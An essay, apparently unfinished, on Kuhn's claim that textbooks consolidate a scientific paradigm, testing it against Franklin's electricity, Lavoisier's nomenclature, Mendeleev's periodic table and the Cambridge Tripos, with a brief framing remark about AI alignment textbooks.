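# Textbooks as instruments of paradigm consolidation, and what they predict for an alignment textbook

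## Kuhn's account of what textbooks do in a science

Teachers use textbooks to train newcomers to a field, while research monographs and survey articles are for people who already work in it. Students of physics or chemistry learn nearly all they know of their subject from textbooks before they begin their own research, and different textbooks would have taught them much the same problems, methods and terms. In a field whose members dispute its problems and methods, the author of a textbook has to choose which to teach. Can the resulting book help to settle the field, or must the field settle by other means before anyone can write a proper textbook?

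Whether textbooks can produce agreement matters in practice for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Alignment researchers still disagree about which problems are central and what would count as solving them, yet several have already written textbooks. The choices in those books may matter a good deal if textbooks can produce agreement; otherwise, the books simply state their authors' views.

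Most discussion of this subject goes back to Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) set out to explain why natural scientists agree as much as they do. He had become interested in the question during a year among social scientists (1958–59), who argued openly about which problems and methods were legitimate, as physicists and biologists seldom did. Kuhn doubted that natural scientists had better answers to the underlying questions, so he thought their agreement must have another source. *Kuhn's Paradigms*, by the philosopher Vasso Kindi, quotes a late interview in which Kuhn recalled that his draft needed scientists to agree on axioms and definitions, but he knew as a historian that they had not. He concluded that they agreed on certain concrete pieces of work, which they had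 all encountered in training.

### From rival schools to a shared paradigm

A *paradigm*, in Kuhn's main sense, is a scientific achievement that a community accepts for a time as the model for its problems and solutions. Ptolemy's computations of planetary position were one, and so was Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Kuhn also used the word more loosely, for all the commitments that come with such an achievement, from theory and instruments to the standards for a good answer. Readers complained about this, and one sympathetic critic, Margaret Masterman, counted more than twenty uses of the word. Kuhn distinguished two of them in a Postscript of 1969. He proposed the name *exemplar* for the narrower one, a concrete solved problem from which students learn to recognise and solve new ones. Physicists, for example, begin with the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and Keplerian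 orbits. Kindi thinks the distinction matters less than Kuhn came to believe, because people who keep following the same exemplars end up with a shared tradition anyway. Textbooks enter Kuhn's theory through exemplars, since students find many of them at the ends of textbook chapters.

Kuhn's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, gives two conditions for an achievement to become a paradigm. It must be striking enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. A new paradigm is largely a "promise of success", visible in a few incomplete examples, and most scientists spend their careers fulfilling that promise. Kuhn called their work *normal science*, meaning research that takes a paradigm for granted and works on the puzzles it leaves open. For instance, Newton's theory of gravitation implied a constant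 of attraction that would be the same for all matter everywhere. Newton could solve his own problems without knowing its size, but later physicists built a series of devices to measure it, which they would have had no reason to do without the theory.

Before a field has an achievement of this kind it is *pre-paradigmatic*, meaning that competing schools work side by side without shared foundations and authors keep arguing from first principles. Kuhn's best-known case is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters. They read one another's work and all held some version of the period's mechanical philosophy, which explained everything by particles in motion, but they could not agree on which effects a theory had to explain first. Some took attraction and the generation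 of electricity by friction as fundamental. They treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound and put off explaining conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Others thought repulsion was as basic as attraction, and had just as much trouble with conduction. A third group began from conduction and described electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

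The theory that electricity was a fluid suggested that it might be bottled, and in the 1740s at least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin worked on explaining the jar almost from the start of his electrical research. Kuhn judged his success to be the most effective argument for his theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Younger electricians adopted it, and the older schools shrank as their members converted or were ignored. Franklin reported that the Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see his own school reduced to himself and one pupil.

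Electricians did not have to agree on everything. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two electric fluids instead of Franklin's one, and electricians were divided for years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and both camps carried on with the same research. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, for example, built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges. Earlier investigators had used ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb knew what to look for because he already accepted that particles of electric fluid act on one another at a distance. Kuhn says that electricians became able to take the foundations of their field for granted at some time between 1740 and 1780.

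In this story, an explanation of a puzzling device brought the schools together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* describes the same general pattern. One school solves the problems that all the schools share, impressively enough to attract members of the others. The solution comes with its own instruments, procedures and vocabulary, so people who accept it come to agree on those as well. Debate over first principles does much less to unite them. Kuhn wrote that the frequent arguments about method in a pre-paradigm period "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement."

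Kuhn later revised part of this account, granting in the Postscript that the rival schools of an unsettled field each have their own paradigm. In his later view, a field matures when it acquires a particular kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures able people that they will succeed. A school with its own model problems and solutions has something to teach, so even a thoroughly divided field can have textbooks, perhaps good ones, each training students in a different school.

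### What Kuhn claimed about textbooks

Wang (2020), in *A Research on Kuhn's Theory of Science Textbooks*, traces Kuhn's interest in textbooks to 1951, when he opened a series of public lectures in Boston by contrasting "textbook science" with "creative science". By the time of *Structure*, he was making several distinct claims about textbooks, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

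Kuhn held that textbooks carry the paradigm to students. In the mid-twentieth-century universities he knew, science students relied mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work. "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963, reproduced in Badino and Navarro, *Pedagogy and Research*, 2013) describes this as the most striking feature of scientific education. Until students are nearly ready to begin a dissertation, teachers seldom ask them to attempt research or show them the papers that scientists write for each other. Musicians and painters, by contrast, learn from the works of other artists. Students of history or philosophy use textbooks but also read classics and current research, so they constantly meet competing answers that they must judge for themselves. "The Essential Tension" (a 1959 talk) adds that textbooks competing for the same science course differ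 mainly in level and teaching detail, while rival textbooks in the social sciences of the time often took different approaches to the same problems.

Kuhn thought this narrow training worked well. He gave the 1959 talk at a conference on scientific creativity, where most of the other speakers were psychologists who praised imagination and open-mindedness. He told them that original scientific work depends on what he called convergent thinking, which students acquire by drilling on problems already solved. Wang summarises the effect Kuhn had in mind as a common mental set, meaning that readers of the same books come to notice the same things and approach new problems in the same way.

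Badino and Navarro suspect that Kuhn was generalising from his own education in theoretical physics, and that he treated the Western university of his day as typical of all times and places. Wang reports a related complaint, that the theory fits physics and chemistry better than subjects bordering on social science. These objections limit the scope of Kuhn's description but do not show that he misdescribed the mature physical sciences. Kuhn himself acknowledged that other fields, such as history and philosophy, train people differently.

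Kuhn also wrote that textbooks "are produced only in the aftermath of a scientific revolution". He thought a textbook expounds accepted theory and illustrates its successful applications, so there has to be an accepted theory first. When a revolution changes a field's language, problems or standards, authors must rewrite the textbooks, and in Kuhn's view the new editions hide that a revolution took place. Badino and Navarro reject the word "only", and the physics textbooks of the early quantum period are the main evidence against it. Wang reports a different objection from the historian Adam Shapiro, that school textbook authors also rewrite their books when the purpose of schooling changes, whether or not the science has.

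According to Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science*, a writer on optics before Newton could take no common belief for granted. He had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, choosing whatever experiments suited him and writing as much to answer other schools as to explain nature. Kuhn credits the textbook with ending this. Once a textbook has set out first principles and justified each concept, a researcher can start where it stops and spend all his effort on finer and more obscure questions. He also writes for a narrower audience. Franklin wrote a book on electricity for anyone who cared to read it, but his successors increasingly wrote articles for other electricians. Kuhn remarked that a modern scientist who writes a book is more likely to damage his professional reputation than to improve it.

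A textbook spares authors from arguing the foundations of their field only if their colleagues accept the same textbook, which Kuhn took for granted. In a divided field, the rival school will say the textbook is wrong, and an author who relied on it will have to argue the foundations after all.

Finally, Kuhn claims that textbooks took over a job once done by the classics of science. Textbooks became common early in the nineteenth century, and later still in newly matured sciences. Until then, each new generation learned which problems and methods were legitimate from famous books such as Newton's *Principia* and *Opticks*, Franklin's *Electricity*, Lavoisier's *Chemistry* and Lyell's *Geology*. This history is hard to square with the claim about timing, that textbooks are written after a field has reached agreement. The *Opticks* contained the work that won people over, so Newton was not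 writing after an agreement about light, and the same people then learned their optics from the book. Readers of a classic met the achievement and the instruction together, so it is hard to tell which persuaded them. A modern textbook usually reports achievements that its author had no part in, so one can at least ask what the teaching added.

### Record or cause

Kuhn did not quite say whether textbooks produce a field's consensus or result from it. He came closest when he called a growing reliance on textbooks "or their equivalent" an "invariable concomitant" of a field's first paradigm. A concomitant only accompanies something else, so the phrase is compatible with textbooks producing agreement, with agreement making textbooks possible, and with one great achievement giving rise to both. Kuhn also gives little support for "invariable". He points back to his second chapter, which never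 compares the date of a field's first textbooks with the date of its first consensus. And because "or their equivalent" lets a classic count wherever a textbook is missing, it is hard to imagine a counterexample.

A textbook's role in scientific agreement can be read in two ways. The textbook may be a *record* of what scientists already agree on, written after some piece of work has convinced them. Or it may be a *cause* of their agreement. The author chooses certain problems, methods and terms and teaches them to a generation that has learned no others, which produces agreement that would otherwise have come later, taken another form, or not come at all.

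Most of what Kuhn wrote suggests that textbooks record a science's first agreement rather than produce it. He explained how the electricians converged on Franklin's account of the Leyden jar without appealing to a textbook, though Franklin's own book was involved. He also wrote that scientists' confidence in their paradigms is what makes a long education through textbooks possible, which puts the agreement before the books. But he clearly thought that textbooks help sustain agreement once it exists. He called them vehicles for perpetuating normal science, and because every generation of scientists retires, somebody has to pass its commitments on. *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure* (2024) finds both ideas in Kuhn, that textbooks give a misleading reconstruction of how science got where it is and that they help drive normal science. Normal science begins only when a field has a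 paradigm, however, so a book that can sustain an existing agreement may be unable to start one.

There are stronger versions of the causal view. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician whose 1935 book Kuhn acknowledged as a forerunner of his own, thought that the handbooks of a science do more than compile its journal papers, since the papers contradict one another and a handbook must not. Its author selects and arranges the material, and Fleck thought the plan behind the selection then guides later research, including which methods count as acceptable and which scientists are forgotten. The historians Kostas Gavroglu and Ana Simões, whom Badino and Navarro quote, describe textbooks from the early period of a discipline as a genre "whose aim was to consolidate a consensus" about language and practices. Fleck's claim about effects is attractive, but he stated it as a general truth and it needs supporting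 cases. Gavroglu and Simões are writing about aims, and an author who intends to unite a field can fail.

By Wang's account, Kuhn observed that Copernicus's theory was technically much easier for his contemporaries than relativity was for Einstein's, yet scientists took more than a century to accept it and only a few years to accept relativity. Kuhn attributed the difference to scientific education and its textbooks. This is weak evidence, because sixteenth-century astronomers also lacked journals, laboratories and anything much like a scientific profession, and any of these might explain the delay. Even if the comparison held, it would show that people trained on textbooks can move together from one paradigm to the next, which may not apply to a field that has no paradigm to move from.

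To separate the two readings, a historian would first establish the order of events. If research papers already shared a book's problems, terms and methods before it came out, its author was recording an existing consensus. The historian can date the change from the papers alone. Kuhn suggested in his preface that a shift in the works scientists cite in their footnotes might indicate a revolution, and the same method could show when a field's members began to rely on the same earlier work. But order alone will not settle the matter, because an author with good judgement may foresee a consensus and publish before it forms.

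A textbook's peculiarities are better evidence that it shaped its field. Every textbook contains choices that the state of the science did not force on its author, such as a notation, an order of topics, or a favourite problem that another author would have left out. When such a choice later appears in the research of people who learned from the book, but not in the research of people who learned from its rivals, the book has added something to the field rather than recorded what was already there. The comparison works best where a department chose the textbook, since students who pick their own may choose one whose outlook they already share.

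A textbook's tone may help a little in judging how much agreement its field has. Wang cites Mary Smyth's study of introductory psychology textbooks, which found that their writers were confident about biology, physiology and statistics but tentative about psychology itself. We would expect this if they were recording how much agreement each subject had, and it counts against the idea that a textbook must always make its field look settled.

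Failed textbooks are the hardest evidence to find, because a book that a divided field ignored goes out of print and historians have little reason to write about it. Anyone who studies only famous textbooks will find them in fields whose members agree, but this may be partly because the agreement made the books famous.

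## How a textbook selects, names and orders what a field knows

The papers on a disputed question contain conflicting results, words used in several senses, and many hedges, while the textbook chapter on the same question gives students a single account. Fleck's account of handbooks describes how such papers are turned into such a chapter.

Fleck ran a bacteriological laboratory in Lvov, then in Poland, and wrote about science as a group activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* explains that he thought each kind of scientific writing had its own authors and readers. The people working on a problem write journal papers for one another, and their claims there are provisional. Scientists with a broader view of the field write the handbook, or *vademecum*, which Fleck compared to a mosaic of many coloured stones.

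His main example, syphilis, illustrates his claim that the author's plan guides later research. Doctors had at various times defined syphilis as a "carnal scourge", which included gonorrhoea and other venereal diseases, and as the disease that mercury treats. If a patient with gonorrhoea takes mercury and doesn't improve, the older definition implies that mercury sometimes fails against syphilis and that doctors should look for a better drug. The mercury definition implies that the patient has a different disease, which doctors should try to identify. A handbook author who uses one definition throughout therefore also chooses which of these questions students will think to ask.

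Fleck did not think authors chose freely. The definitions in a developed science depend on one another, so accepting one can rule out others, and he said that a "numerous council" decides whether a phenomenon exists. Yet he also wrote that "the textbook changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact." If the council has already decided, the author is recording its decision, which is less interesting than when the author decides first.

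### How a claim loses its hedges

Bruno Latour spent nearly two years in the 1970s observing a hormone laboratory in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar sorted scientific statements into five types, according to how much of a claim's origin is still attached to it. An invented claim about an invented hormone, velin, can pass through all five:

1. A speculation, typically at the end of a paper or in conversation: velin may have something to do with sleep.
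2. A claim that comes with the limits of its evidence: twelve young male mice seemed to sleep longer after injections of velin, but nobody has tried females.
3. A claim that still has an owner: Marsh's laboratory reported that velin lengthens sleep in mice.
4. A plain assertion: velin lengthens sleep in mice.
5. An assumption so familiar that nobody states it: a researcher studying something else mentions giving her mice velin before a brain scan, and no reader asks why.

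Badino and Navarro quote Latour and Woolgar's finding that textbooks contain many type 4 sentences. An author can turn a type 3 sentence into type 4 just by deleting "Marsh's laboratory reported that". If, say, four other laboratories have since repeated the experiment, the deletion reflects what everyone now believes. If none has, it makes the claim look better supported than it is. The student can't tell which happened, because the sentence is the same either way. Other specialists can, and one who doubts the result will go on writing "Marsh's claim that velin lengthens sleep", restoring the attribution.

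Not every field writes its textbooks this way. *Instructional Manuals of Boundary‐Work* (Flis, 2016) describes Mary Smyth's close study of the chapters on memory and social interaction in psychology textbooks. She found that psychology textbooks keep the history of a fact, which biology textbooks tend to drop, and give the reader study after study with names, references and qualifications. Smyth called the paradigm "one of doing, not one of knowing," and thought students learned from these textbooks that a psychologist must always present evidence.

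Psychologists may agree less than biologists do, but Smyth had another explanation. Biology students arrive with no opinions about enzymes, whereas psychology students already have views about memory and other people, so a psychology textbook has to cite evidence to persuade them. One way to test this explanation is to check whether textbooks also cite evidence for findings that psychologists no longer dispute, as they should if Smyth is right. Two chapter topics are too few to settle the question, and Flis points out that nobody has established when the habit of citing evidence began. Either way, Smyth's study suggests that a textbook can teach a field's standards of evidence even where the field has few settled results.

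### Lavoisier's names

In the early 1780s most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought every flammable body contained and gave off as it burned. They said a metal heated in air turned to powder, or *calx*, because it had lost its phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier pointed out that the calx weighs more than the metal, and argued that the metal had combined with part of the air. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, called that part "dephlogisticated air", while Lavoisier called it oxygen.

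On 17 April 1787 Lavoisier read the Academy of Sciences in Paris a memoir on the need to reform chemical names. He published it that year in the *Méthode de nomenclature chimique*, together with contributions from Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, Claude-Louis Berthollet and Antoine-François de Fourcroy. Their system named compounds by their composition. Oil of vitriol became sulphuric acid, the acid with less oxygen became sulphurous acid, and a calx became an oxide. Phlogiston was awkward to defend in the new language, because anyone who called a calx an oxide had already granted that the metal had gained oxygen.

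Lavoisier's textbook, the *Traité élémentaire de chimie*, followed in 1789. In its preface he explained that he had meant only to expand the memoir on names, but it had turned into an elementary treatise as he worked. He also said that a book for beginners should leave out the history of the science and the opinions of earlier chemists, which would only distract them. Students therefore learned about oxygen without learning about the controversy over it. The book opens with gases and combustion, where Lavoisier's theory was strongest, goes on to tables of compounds under their new names, and ends with a long account of the instruments, so that readers could do the experiments themselves.

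The *Traité* also lists thirty-three simple substances. The magazine *Distillations* contrasts the new idea of a simple substance with Aristotle's four elements, which nobody could observe. Lavoisier and his contemporaries counted a substance as simple if no known means could decompose it. Chemists could therefore correct the list, for example by removing lime if someone decomposed it.

But some of the entries in Lavoisier's table of elements came from theory. He named oxygen from the Greek for "acid-former" because he believed that all acids contain it. He therefore concluded that muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, consisted of oxygen and another substance. He listed that substance as the "muriatic radical" in the same table as iron and sulphur, although nobody had isolated it, and students learned about it there for two decades. The acid actually consists of hydrogen and chlorine.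 Humphry Davy argued in 1810 that chlorine is an element, and the radical disappeared from chemistry.

The leading chemists of Paris had rejected phlogiston before the *Traité* was published, which counts against giving the book much of the credit for the theory's defeat. In 1785 Lavoisier decomposed water and re-formed it on a large scale in front of invited witnesses. Berthollet came over to his side that year, and Fourcroy and Guyton had done so by 1787. In 1788 the group published Marie-Anne Paulze Lavoisier's French translation of a defence of phlogiston by the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, with their own rebuttals. In 1789 they founded the journal *Annales de chimie* because the editor of the main existing journal was hostile to them.

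The book may have had more effect on newcomers. In 1791 Lavoisier wrote to the chemist Jean-Antoine Chaptal that all the young chemists were adopting the theory, and concluded that the revolution in chemistry was complete. But by then a young chemist could also have learned the theory from Fourcroy's lectures or from Chaptal's own textbook of 1790. The new words, though distinctive, do not help to trace the influence of the *Traité* either, because they came from the *Méthode*, which four people wrote and many others copied.

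### Atoms and equivalents in French schools

Nineteenth-century chemists largely shared Lavoisier's names but disagreed for decades about atoms. One gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. Chemists who wanted to rely only on what they could weigh assigned 1 to hydrogen and 8 to oxygen, called these numbers *equivalents*, and wrote water as HO. Atomists held that a particle of water contains two atoms of hydrogen and one of oxygen, which makes an oxygen atom sixteen times as heavy as a hydrogen atom and water H₂O. Chemists could not decide between the two by weighing alone, since both give the same proportions.

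The atomists could appeal to a law Amedeo Avogadro proposed in 1811, that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. Bensaude-Vincent (1986), in *Mendeleev's periodic system of chemical elements*, notes that chemists long ignored it, partly because of this dispute and partly because of its vocabulary. Avogadro called atoms "elementary molecules", while André-Marie Ampère, who proposed the same law three years later, called atoms "molecules" and molecules "particles".

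In France, the state influenced what textbooks taught. *Education and Textbooks* (Simon and García-Belmar, 2016) describes how textbooks became central to teaching as secondary schools expanded between the late eighteenth and the mid-nineteenth century. A school textbook follows a syllabus, has readers who must use it, and is often revised because the curriculum has changed. The official French programmes kept to equivalents rather than atomic weights until the 1890s. Adolphe Wurtz, the leading French atomist, had published an elementary textbook of "modern chemistry" in the 1860s, but an author who wanted to sell to schools had to prepare pupils for the official examinations and could hardly base his book on atomic formulas such as H₂O. Marcellin Berthelot, the most powerful opponent of atoms, held high office in public education and was briefly its minister.

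The French case shows that textbooks can be a poor measure of a field's agreement. Schoolbooks of about 1880 followed the syllabus in teaching equivalents, but French chemists had not settled the question. Wurtz and Berthelot had argued about atoms before the Academy of Sciences three years earlier. The case also counts against a strong view of textbooks' influence, because French chemists eventually adopted atoms although most of them had learned equivalents at school. The schoolbooks may have delayed them, but so may Berthelot, and it is hard to see how to separate the two effects.

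### Mendeleev's fifty-five elements

Simon observes in *Textbooks* that historians have usually valued textbooks for reflecting knowledge and seldom for transforming it. The periodic table is the best-known case in which they credit a textbook with transforming knowledge.

Dmitri Mendeleev began teaching the general chemistry course at St Petersburg University in October 1867. According to Physics Today's *A look at the first published periodic table* (2019), most Russian textbooks were translations, and their science was out of date by the time they appeared. Mendeleev decided to write his own, the *Principles of Chemistry*. He also needed the money, having just bought a country estate, according to Science First Hand's *Mendeleev*. He delivered the first volume in late 1868. When he began the second in January 1869, he had covered only eight of the 63 known elements: hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen,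 oxygen, fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. He had to fit the other 55 into the one remaining volume, and there was no obvious order for them.

He did have reliable atomic weights for many of them. After a congress at Karlsruhe in 1860, where Stanislao Cannizzaro argued for Avogadro's law, many chemists had begun to calculate the weights in the same way. Mendeleev started with the lightest elements and put them in order of weight. Without hydrogen, the order begins with lithium (7), beryllium (9.4), boron (11), carbon (12), nitrogen (14), oxygen (16) and fluorine (19). Their valences, the number of bonds each usually forms, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Sodium (23) comes next and behaves like lithium, magnesium (24) behaves like beryllium, and so on up to chlorine (35.5), which behaves like fluorine. Potassium (39) then starts the series again.

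After potassium the pattern gets harder to follow. Five elements lie between lithium and fluorine, and five between sodium and chlorine, but chemists already knew twelve between potassium and bromine. If Mendeleev split this long row in two, vanadium fell between phosphorus and arsenic, which are much more like each other than either is like vanadium. If he kept it whole, the short rows had a gap between beryllium and boron, where he had no reason to expect an unknown element. He rejected both layouts, although modern tables developed from them, and settled on a third. He dated the manuscript 17 February 1869 in the Russian calendar (1 March in western Europe).

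This table also had gaps, but Mendeleev had reasons for them. The next known element after zinc (65.2) was arsenic (75), which clearly belonged with phosphorus, so the places beside aluminium and silicon were empty. He filled them with question marks and the weights 68 and 70, and put two more question marks at 45 and 180. According to Physics Today, he first meant the question marks as placeholders to make a teaching tool work. If so, he changed his mind within weeks. In the paper he wrote to accompany the table, he already predicted undiscovered relatives of aluminium and silicon with weights between 65 and 75. The paper survives in a German abstract, which is translated in Le Moyne College's *Mendeleev's First Periodic Table*.

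The table put uranium in the wrong place, with less than half its true atomic weight, and its last few rows were mostly wrong. Mendeleev spent much of the next two years working on it, and this research changed the order of the *Principles*, which he was still writing. By the end of 1870 he had decided that vanadium and phosphorus really were related, since their compounds richest in oxygen resemble each other. In 1871, in the second part of the book, he printed a new table using the layout he had earlier rejected.

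So arranging a textbook did produce new knowledge here. The author of a chemistry survey has to put every element somewhere, whereas the author of a research paper can leave the awkward ones out. But discovering the periodic law didn't require writing a textbook. By the broadest count that Le Moyne College cites, six people discovered it independently in the 1860s. Lothar Meyer, Mendeleev's German rival, also put a table of elements into a textbook, but John Newlands, in London, was not writing one. The new atomic weights probably contributed more to these discoveries than teaching did.

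The evidence that the *Principles* brought chemists to agree on the table is much weaker. A colleague presented Mendeleev's paper to the Russian Chemical Society on 6 March in his absence. The members put off discussing it until the next meeting and then never did. Chemists in western Europe learned of the table from the German abstract, which lost the main idea by mistranslating "periodicity" as "stepwise variation". Meyer soon pointed out that the variation was periodic, and he and Mendeleev later quarrelled over the credit.

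Then other chemists began to find the missing elements. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium in 1875. Its atomic weight was 69.7, and Mendeleev had predicted 68. Scandium followed in 1879 and germanium in 1886. The historian Michael Gordin, in Princeton University's *Science historian Gordin discusses Mendeleev's periodic table, now turning 150 years old* (2019), gives these successes as the main reason Mendeleev's table outlasted the earlier ones, and adds that Mendeleev defended his priority aggressively and outlived his competitors. Le Moyne College's notes suggest that the predictions helped but were not the chief reason for the table's acceptance. Neither account credits students who had learned chemistry from the *Principles*. Few students outside Russia can have done so by then, because the first English translation came out in 1891, five years after germanium was discovered.

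## How textbook exercises train researchers

Most science textbooks give students problems to solve as well as chapters to read. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. In his 1969 Postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argued that these students had not really learned the theory yet, whereas most philosophers of science in his day would have said that they knew it and needed practice in applying it. He thought that later problems may only make a student quicker, but that the first ones teach things about nature that the student could not have learned from the chapter alone. *Kuhn's education* (Isaac, 2011) argues that everything else in the book rests on this claim, including the accounts of crisis and revolution.

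### One law, many equations

Kuhn's example is Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration). A sociologist could hear physicists all use the formula without objection and still not know whether they agreed about what it means. She would have to find out whether they identified the same forces, masses and accelerations in the same experiment. Physicists nearly always do, and Kuhn wanted to know how they had learned to.

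The formula alone is little help, because physicists write it differently for each problem. Kuhn called it a "law-sketch". When a stone falls freely, the only force on it is its weight, mg. If s is the distance it has fallen, f = ma becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

The mass cancels, so heavy and light stones fall with the same acceleration, g.

Now suppose that the stone swings on a string of length l. Its weight still pulls straight down, but the string pulls too, and the stone can only move along an arc. The student has to see that the string pulls at right angles to the arc, so it neither speeds the stone up nor slows it down. He also has to see that only part of the weight acts along the arc, namely mg sin θ, where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical. Distance along the arc is l times the angle, so f = ma becomes

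mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

The minus sign is there because the weight pulls the stone back towards its lowest point. A student can't learn from f = ma alone to ignore the string. Two weights joined by springs are harder still and need two equations, because each weight's position affects the force on the other. The equations for a gyroscope hardly look like f = ma.

According to Kuhn, a student who is stuck makes progress by seeing the new problem as like one he has already solved. After enough problems, he sees physical situations as other physicists do. Kuhn doubted that anyone could replace this ability with a full list of rules, and he called it "tacit knowledge", a phrase he borrowed from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He did not think it was mysterious, and was experimenting with a computer program to study how it works. He also thought that specialists have less in common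 as the examples they learn from diverge. Solid-state physicists and field theorists both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but share only its elementary applications.

### From a rolling ball to a leaking tank

Kuhn thought that researchers solve new problems in the same way, and he illustrated this with a historical sequence. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another slope, however steep. He learned to see the ball as similar to a pendulum with all its weight at one point. In modern terms, a body moving at speed v can rise by v²/2g.

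Christiaan Huygens then studied a pendulum whose weight is spread out, such as a swinging rod. On their own, the parts near the pivot would swing faster than the parts near the tip, but in a rod they have to move together. Huygens wanted to find the length of the point pendulum that would keep time with the whole body. He imagined the body as a set of Galileo's point pendulums, joined together until they separate at the bottom of the swing. Each would then rise as far as its own speed allowed, and he assumed that their common centre of gravity would rise exactly as far as it had fallen.

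Suppose a uniform rod of length L turns at a rate ω as it passes the bottom of its swing. A piece at distance r from the pivot moves at ωr, so once freed from the rod it rises by ω²r²/2g. The average rise along the rod is ω²L²/6g. This must equal the height the rod's centre fell, which is kL/2 if the rod started at an angle to the vertical whose cosine is 1 − k. So ω² = 3gk/L. For a point pendulum of length l, the same reasoning gives ω² = 2gk/l. The two rates are equal when l is two-thirds of L, so a metre rod swings at the same rate as a small weight on a string about 67 centimetres long.

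In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's analysis of the pendulum to find how fast water leaves a hole in a tank. In a short interval a little water escapes, and the effect on the centre of gravity is the same as if that water had dropped from the surface to the hole, a distance h. Bernoulli then imagined each particle of water moving upward separately with the speed it had gained. As with the pendulum, the centre of gravity must rise as far as it fell. If the hole is small, the water in the tank hardly moves, so the escaping water must account for all of the rise. If its speed is v, then v²/2g = h, and the water comes out at the speed of a body that has fallen freely from the surface to the hole.

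Physicists of the time used one law for all three problems, "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn remarked that these words mean almost nothing to someone who has never worked the problems, and most readers who try to apply the law to the leaking tank will probably agree. But Huygens and Bernoulli were not doing exercises, and nobody could have told them the answers. The sequence is good evidence of how research in mechanics proceeded, but it supports the claim about students only if drilling gives them the ability Bernoulli had, which Kuhn largely assumed.

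### Exercises need agreed answers

Students can learn from a problem in this way only if someone can tell them whether they have solved it. A student who gets the wrong equation for the pendulum concludes that he has misread the situation and tries to see it differently. If physicists disagreed about the equation, he could just as well conclude that he belonged to a different school of thought. So an exercise needs an answer the field agrees on, or at least an agreed way to check answers.

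Kuhn thought research in a settled field has the same feature. In *Normal Science*, Schindler compares such research to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the player assumes that the pieces fit together and does not trim them to make them fit. For about sixty years after the *Principia*, physicists could not derive the Moon's orbit correctly from Newton's law of gravitation. A few proposed changing the law, but by 1750 there was a solution that kept it unchanged. Kuhn wrote that when a result comes nowhere near the expected one, colleagues usually count it as the scientist's failure.

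Researchers can agree on the answers to exercises while disagreeing about the foundations of their subject, as Kuhn noted of the chemists who disputed atoms. Both sides would have marked 24 grams correct if a teacher had asked how much oxygen combines with three grams of hydrogen, but a pupil's formula for water would have depended on which side the pupil was on.

### Cambridge and Moscow

An examination can also create the agreement, at least among the people who sit it. The Mathematical Tripos, Cambridge's final examination in mathematics, ranked candidates by their total marks. Those in the top class were called "wranglers", and the highest-ranked was the senior wrangler. *Masters of Theory* (Warwick, 2003) opens with about a hundred students starting nine days of exam papers in January 1876. Ambitious students prepared with private coaches, the most influential of whom from the 1860s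 to the 1880s was Edward Routh, according to Physics World.

Cambridge kept Newton's notation for calculus long after mathematicians on the Continent had adopted a different one. In 1816 three young Cambridge mathematicians, Charles Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock, published a translation of a French textbook that used the Continental notation. Peacock became an examiner the next year and set questions using that notation. Students who wanted a high place now had a reason to learn from the new book, and within a few years the old notation was going out of use. The textbook contributed to the change, but I doubt it would have had much effect without the examination.

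Examiners could even teach new results. *Wranglers and Physicists*, in the London Review of Books, notes that an examiner of James Clerk Maxwell's standing could reasonably announce a discovery by asking candidates to prove it. Stokes's theorem, now a standard tool of electromagnetism, first appeared in print as a question in an 1854 prize examination for the best wranglers, and Maxwell was one of the candidates. Most people in the field had never seen the question, so they had not agreed on the answer beforehand. But a candidate who found a proof could check it himself, which is much easier in mathematics than in most subjects.

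The Tripos's effect on research is harder to determine. SIAM News' *The Tripos in a Century of Mathematical Physics at Cambridge University* (2004) points out that many senior wranglers later contributed little or nothing to research, although the major Cambridge researchers had all done well in the examination. Such a demanding examination also selects people who were already good at mathematics, so shared habits are better evidence of training than talent is. Warwick's book traces such habits into the way Cambridge received relativity. Ebenezer Cunningham, senior wrangler in 1902, took up Einstein's theory early and developed its mathematics, but kept the ether that Einstein had called superfluous.

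Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz's *Course of Theoretical Physics* looks like a better test of what books can do. It takes the shortest route to solving particular problems and spends little time on foundations. Badino and Navarro cite the historian Karl Hall's study of how it shaped the style of Soviet physics research. But Landau also taught in person, so Soviet physicists could have picked up his style from him or his pupils rather than from the books. He set would-be students a demanding examination, the "theoretical minimum", and Ginzburg, in *A tribute by Vitaly Ginzburg*, calls him "an educator by inclination". A cleaner comparison would be physicists abroad who read the English translations, which began in 1951, and never met Landau.

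### Feynman diagrams and the limits of print

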